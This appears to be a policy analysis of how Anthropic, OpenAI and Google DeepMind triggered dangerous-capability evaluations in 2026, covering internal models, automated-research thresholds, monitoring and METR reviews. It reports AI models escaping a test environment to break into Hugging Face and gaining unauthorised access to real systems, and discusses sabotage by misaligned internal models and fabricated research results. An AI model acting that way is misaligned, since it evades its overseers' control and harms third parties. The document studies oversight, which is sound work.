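According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also decided that the model did not meet its automated-research threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The summary mentions a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, but Anthropic did not expect this to double the pace of AI progress because extra work brings diminishing returns.

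Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess that if AI let employees do their work four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by a factor of 1.75, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. The author thought it very unlikely that employees were really working four times as fast, but would have roughly halved a five-year forecast for AI matching human researchers if they were. An uncertain estimate of staff productivity could therefore greatly change how close the company seemed to the threshold.

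### Claude Opus 4.8 and the summer releases

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic concluded that the model, released on 28 May, "does not advance the capability frontier". Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all of Anthropic's tests and was the company's most capable model available to everyone. But it was weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had already published an analysis of Mythos Preview's risks.

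The rule required a comparison with "all models" whose risks Anthropic had publicly analysed, so a model weaker than even one of them did not count as significantly more capable. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish a new analysis, even though the new model was stronger than any the public had had before. Most people could not use the stronger model it was compared with.

Anthropic still published an analysis in the Opus 4.8 card. It covered weapons, automated research and misalignment, and considered how the model affected Anthropic's earlier conclusions. Although Opus 4.8 was the weaker model, its general release meant more people could use it, so Anthropic had to restore the two risks from outside use that it had left out for Mythos Preview.

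For automated research, Anthropic relied on Opus 4.8's position between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and on examples of its work. The card includes five cases in which Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers. In some it made things up, and in others it ignored a correction or skipped an easy check. These examples help readers understand the judgment, but readers can't tell from five failures how often the model succeeds.

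The card also fills a gap in the policy, which doesn't say who decides whether a model is significantly more capable. Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and get comments from colleagues. The Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the model affects the latest Risk Report. That question is slightly different, but answering it also requires looking at how much the model has changed.

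Three more releases followed by the end of July:

- **Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.** These were two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the model "advances our capability frontier" and was the most capable it had ever trained.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.** Anthropic found that it did not advance the frontier, but that its misalignment risk, though very low, was higher than for earlier Sonnet models.
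- **Claude Opus 5.** Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, and about as good at AI research as Mythos 5.

It is useful to check first whether a model advances the frontier, because one that doesn't can't be "significantly more capable" either. A model that does advance the frontier may still not meet that standard, since its lead over earlier models may be tiny.

METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to measure how far the model had advanced. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. But METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. It concluded that the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported this.

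### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next major upgrade on 9 November. Fable and Mythos again share the same underlying model, so a single capability assessment can cover both, although Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Outside observers described the improvement in different terms. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, called the new model "moderately more capable than the old model". Since informed readers can differ between "substantial" and "moderate", a rule that depends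 on "significant" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. In this case, that judgment made little difference to what Anthropic had to publish, because the system card included an update to its misalignment analysis.

METR's findings were from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR still had much better access than the public usually has. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and ten working days of access to the model. An evaluator with that much data could check a claim about the size of an improvement if a developer asked it to.

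Anthropic did publish some measurements of the change in biology. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a research problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, about 80% more than the 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

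Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed the decision. Readers had the measurements for Mythos 5.2 but no limit to compare them with, whereas for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 they knew the limit was a fourfold increase but not what Anthropic had measured.

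### GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

GPT-6.2 Astra needed dangerous-capability tests because it was a frontier model bound for release, whether or not it was much better than its predecessor. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyber risk more than two months before the November launch, based on what the model could do and without comparing it with an earlier one.

The slight changes that OpenAI makes to models after release, as with GPT-5.6, would not normally need new tests under its rule for updates.

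Google also measured Gemini 4 Argon against fixed levels of danger in its October report on the model. If Argon came from a new foundational training run, as its version number suggests, it needed a full assessment even if it wasn't materially better than Gemini 3 Pro.

| Release (2026) | Compared with | Judgment about the change | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Opus 4.5 | exceeds it | sabotage report |
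| Claude Mythos Preview, April | all earlier models, chiefly Opus 4.6 | significantly more capable | separate risk update |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | does not advance the frontier | voluntary analysis in the card |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Fable 5 | not more capable overall | risk assessment in the card |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Fable 5.1 (by METR) | "substantial step" (METR) | risk update in the card |
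| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | none needed | frontier model for release | tests against OpenAI's thresholds |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | none needed for a new training run | – | tests against Google's capability levels |

Anthropic's reasoning is the easiest to follow, because it usually names the comparison model and explains how the new model affects its earlier conclusions. It also has more to explain, because only Anthropic, of the three developers, bases its decisions about flagship models on the size of the improvement. OpenAI and Google test every new flagship, so they don't need to make that judgment. None of the judgments in the table relies on a published figure for how much improvement triggers new evaluations.

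### The November decision on automated research

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to describe its business risks in a registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of one paragraph about the pace of AI research.

In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. According to Zinner, the company had added by the time of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a week later, that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its automated-research threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its expectations for later models and on how fast its work was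 advancing overall, not on anything its current models had shown.

The Mythos 5.2 card, dated the day before, reported that Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since the card was about one model and the filing was about where the company expected its research to go.

The policy allows for this difference. One way to meet the threshold is with a model that can replace Anthropic's researchers, and the company did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that. The other way only requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so no existing model needs to have a particular ability.

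There are good reasons to count expectations. Benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. Anthropic's figures were already close to the threshold. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 "plausible".

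METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

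METR published a wider study on the same day. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to AI itself. This is close to Anthropic's threshold but not identical, because the policy doesn't use the previous year's pace as its baseline.

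Mowshowitz cited METR's estimate to argue that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met for Mythos 5.2. The objection is weak on whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, but stronger on the second route, because the policy already counted expected progress on 9 November and Anthropic's forecasts can hardly have changed much overnight. Someone who read only the card would have misunderstood the company's position, even if every statement about the model was correct.

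### Why model-by-model rules miss a change of pace

A rule that compares one model with another measures how much they differ but not how much time passed between them. Suppose Anthropic's models normally gain 12 points a year on its capability index and it releases one every two months, so each scores two points higher than the last. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, Anthropic could keep the same schedule, with gains of four points per release, or release a model every month, with gains still at two points.

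If staff treat five points as significant, and Anthropic publishes an analysis of each model so that it becomes part of the next comparison, no release meets the test on either schedule. Each step on the monthly schedule is the same size as before, so staff could correctly decide twelve times in a row that the new model was not significantly more capable, even while models were improving twice as fast as before.

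METR's "on-trend" verdict on Mythos 5 has a related weakness, because a model can fit a recent trend that has become steeper. Comparing each model with the best one from a year earlier would help, because the gain in this example would rise from 12 points to 24. Anthropic's threshold for the overall pace serves a similar purpose, but it is separate from the rule about new releases.

A decision based on future models is also hard to check, because testers would need Anthropic's forecasts, not just a released model to examine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. The filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic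 had in mind or give the speedup it expected, so outsiders can't later compare the forecast with the result.

The November decision also leaves unclear how to apply duties that attach to a particular model, such as the compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, because Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold without naming a model that had done so. It could read the review rule as applying to its next report or as taking effect only with a future model. On 10 November, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

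## 2023 to 2026: models in training and models used only inside the company

An AI model can speed up its developer's research as soon as staff start using it, which may be weeks before its release. A trigger tied to release therefore leads to a late evaluation, or to none if the company keeps the model for its own staff. The earliest frameworks avoided this problem because their triggers were based on training compute, which a developer uses whether or not it releases the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later moved their triggers away from the training run, then added separate rules for internal models.

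### From the training run to the release

Under the compute multiples in the first frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a test could come due in the middle of a training run, even if the developer kept the model for its own staff. If a model was trained with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor, OpenAI's rule would have called for three tests during the run on compute alone, at two, four and eight times its predecessor's compute. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules would have called for one each.

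Anthropic's second policy, from October 2024, dropped the explicit test during training but still covered internal models. A model could count as "notably more capable" whether or not Anthropic planned to release it, and Anthropic anticipated in the policy that some assessed models would stay inside the company.

OpenAI moved its trigger for evaluations furthest towards release in April 2025, when it focused its rule on planned external deployments and made tests during training depend on its forecasts. Google followed in September 2025 by tying its full assessment to a model's first external release. Google also compares checkpoints, but at the end of a round of post-training, when the model is nearly finished.

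| Framework | Tests during training | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | at each compute multiple, even mid-run | same rule |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | compute tracked in pretraining; no explicit mid-run test | same rule |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | no set tests | public analysis if the extra risk is significant |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | at each doubling of effective compute | same rule |
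| OpenAI, April 2025 | at a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts suggest a severe risk | agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | at each compute multiple and every three months (an aim) | same rule |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "regularly" | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | no set interval | safety case for large-scale use at critical levels for AI research |
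| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | comparison after a round of post-training | as before, plus high-risk uses at the stealth level |

### Why release can be too late

For some dangers, the riskiest period may come before release. Anthropic expects in its current policy that, in the near term, sabotage by misaligned models will mostly be a concern for systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a model could influence how the company trains its successors and "the evidence used to assess their safety". A test at release can't undo this influence. If a model has spent six weeks writing code and training data for its successor, any flaws it introduced may already be in the new model.

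Staff may also use a model with fewer restrictions than customers do. The company's internal tools can give the model access to source code, computing clusters and confidential data, and the company may switch off the product's misuse filters for research.

A model can cause harm even earlier, while it is still in training or under test. OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In its later account of Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as release.

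The argument is weaker for other risks. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is mainly dangerous once outsiders can use it, so a test shortly before release may be early enough unless someone steals the weights first.

### What the internal rules require

OpenAI's rule for internal models is the most direct, because it calls for tests of any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier. The rule covers only agentic systems, but this probably excludes few frontier models now, since developers routinely run them as agents.

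Google DeepMind's rule mainly governs what happens after a model reaches a critical level. In September 2025, the company extended its safety cases from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models at its critical levels for AI research. But the main trigger for a full assessment remained a model's first external release. If Google never planned to release a model, something else would have to prompt the tests that show whether it had reached a critical level.

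Anthropic's rules require a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. At a minimum, the report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed publicly.

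The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, not when staff start using the model. If staff start using it on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 20 April, the analysis is due on 20 May, 80 days after first use. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the system card, Anthropic deployed an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It published the system card and the separate risk update on 7 April, 42 days later. If the internal rule applied, Anthropic met the deadline only if it made its determination on or after 8 March. That is quite possible, since a company learns a lot about a model by using it. A rule based only on release would have allowed the same six weeks of internal use without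 requiring any analysis.

Neither of Anthropic's internal rules covers chemical or biological weapons. That omission makes sense while only staff can use the model, but anyone who stole the weights could use them for any purpose.

### Model 2

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2. Axios reported the same day that staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The Risk Report covered models in use on 15 July, so the public learned of Model 2 at least 30 days after staff began using it.

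Anthropic rated Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It found a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but nothing like the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The scores, as thezvi reported them, suggest that the size of the improvement depends on what one measures. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which thezvi equated with roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the differences were larger:

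| Model | Score on substituting for researchers |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Under a trigger based on the general index, Model 2 might have counted as a minor update, even though it scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the test closest to the work that speeds up AI development. thezvi guessed that Anthropic had built the model for internal tasks and not bothered to add many general skills. However, a higher score on this test doesn't always mean a more capable model, since Mythos Preview also beat the newer Mythos 5, by 4.5 points.

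Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. Developers usually test internal models to find out what the models can do before staff depend on them, which is harder when the tests have become too easy.

Model 2 was in scope because of the comparison in Anthropic's policy. The previous Risk Report, from February, covered no model stronger than Opus 4.6. Model 2 surpassed Mythos 5, and staff used it heavily to build AI, so it could plausibly pose much greater risks from misalignment and automated research than any model in that report.

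The rule for analyses between Risk Reports compares a model with a wider set of models, including those Anthropic has analysed in system cards. Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall, so Anthropic could reasonably have decided that the rule didn't require it to publish a separate analysis. The public may therefore have learned about Model 2 only because a Risk Report was due.

Anthropic may find it easier to leave the next such model out of a Risk Report, because Model 2 has now appeared in one and become part of the baseline. Anthropic need not include a slightly stronger successor unless it deploys that model for large-scale, fully autonomous research or finds some other significant increase in risk. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions" of models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The August report also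 mentions a Model 1, which was broadly similar to the Mythos models. Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely, even internally.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities will provide less reassurance with each stronger internal model, which is a good argument for repeating the analysis whenever one goes into heavy use.

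Model 2 was also the strongest of the mid-July models that METR thought had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. By the time METR published this view, almost four months later, Anthropic had newer models.

### Astra before release

OpenAI planned to release Astra, so its framework required dangerous-capability tests at some point before launch. The tests came early enough to change how OpenAI's staff handled the model.

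On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after experts gave their assessments and several days of internal evaluations showed significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding. OpenAI named no tests and gave no scores in the announcement, and published Astra's benchmark score and the results of its expert trials only later.

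A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

"Cannot rule out" is a lower standard than a finding that the model has the capability, and OpenAI was still testing Astra when it made the announcement. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, on 1 September. Without waiting for that result, OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored all its agentic uses and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements. Otherwise, staff could have run Astra under weaker controls for those 25 days. OpenAI also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

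OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, citing the model's cyber capabilities, and told the White House about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

Because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and expand its monitoring. As of 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a model it did not name, while staff did smaller runs to study behaviour and check their safeguards. A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation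 workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI's framework has a rule on halting development of Critical models, but OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It allowed work that met the new security requirements to continue. This is consistent with the rule if those requirements were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

OpenAI also changed what triggers monitoring after the episode. Before July, it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't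 establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Unlike a release-based trigger, this rule applies to a model during training, whether or not the company plans to release it. It also uses a fixed comparison model, so a series of small gains can't go unnoticed as it could with a moving baseline. But it requires monitoring, not a new assessment of what the model can do. If Astra had been meant for internal use only, OpenAI's duty to test it would have depended on whether staff considered it a substantially better agent or had forecast a severe risk.

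Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would first give Astra to a small group, including the US government, and that the launch was already some weeks late. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model could help defenders without helping attackers too much.

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks for pre-release models. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations.

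### Anthropic's internal review and the 14-day wait

Anthropic reviews models before it deploys them internally, and its August Risk Report includes a section on the process. The scaling policy doesn't list tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

The policy does require Anthropic to review some of these decisions afterward. If an in-scope model goes into internal use between Risk Reports and would not otherwise appear in one, the next report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable given new information. This review comes too late to prevent a mistake, but knowing they will have to explain a decision gives staff a reason to record the evidence for it.

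Internal use can be part of the review. thezvi considered a properly monitored pilot inside the company valuable evidence about whether a model was misaligned. A pilot lets staff see the model do real work before everyone relies on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, so the company has been willing to delay its own use as well as its customers'.

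On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a further restriction, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The restriction covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the time to test the model or use it for safety work. Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation, which included limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

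The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one, which then starts on the next. In a simple version of this loop, each generation depends on the one before:

time per generation = time to build the next model + wait

A 14-day wait slows development only slightly at a moderate pace, but more as the pace increases. If building a model takes 60 days, the wait lengthens each generation to 74 days and reduces the number of generations in a year from about six to about five. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the wait more than doubles the cycle, from 10 days to 24. However fast building becomes, Anthropic could complete no more than 26 generations a year.

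The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models can keep working on the successor during the 14 days. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would limit the same loop to four to six generations a year. The Straits Times attributed the shorter period to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the 14-day wait.

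Anthropic once hoped to complete a comprehensive assessment in a month. A 14-day wait is about half that, so it allows only a shorter round of testing before the model begins capabilities research. A 60-day wait would give testers time to finish a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic also still has to decide what counts as a new frontier model. If another month of reinforcement learning made an existing model much better at research, the wait would apply only if Anthropic treated the improved checkpoint as new.

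### Cost, unfinished models and secrecy

Earlier testing and closer supervision are expensive and take time. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. It also reported that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) described a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work.

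Those figures cover much more than testing, and the spending helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. Still, the figures show why a company would resist a rule that required a full assessment of every checkpoint.

Unfinished models are also harder to test. A model fresh from pretraining may not follow instructions or use tools reliably, so a low score may mean only that its training is incomplete. Testers can fine-tune a copy to bring out more of its abilities, but that takes time, and the main model may have changed by the time they finish. Testing one checkpoint is not always enough either, since no single checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on every test.

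This is a good reason not to rely on one early test, but it only weakly supports delaying evaluation until release. A high score on a checkpoint is a warning whatever happens later in training, although a low score proves little. The Astra results were preliminary but enough to justify stricter controls. Developers could run automated tests on many checkpoints and save expert assessments for high scores and for models about to be used widely inside the company.

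Testing can itself create risks, because evaluators sometimes turn off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. They had done so in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and some of those models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Testing earlier means running less familiar models without safeguards, so developers need to secure the test environment first. OpenAI now recommends security controls to outside organisations that run higher-risk tests on its models.

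The hardest objection to answer is that a detailed report on an internal model can help competitors. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October study for this reason. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

METR's earlier review of misalignment risk, by Jurkovic and colleagues, drew on much less evidence because it used only the internal Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. With wider access later, METR could make a better-informed judgment about unreleased models, but readers had to take more of that judgment on trust.

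California receives confidential summaries that competitors cannot read. But these summaries cover only the assessments a company has made, so they don't establish when the company has to test an internal model.
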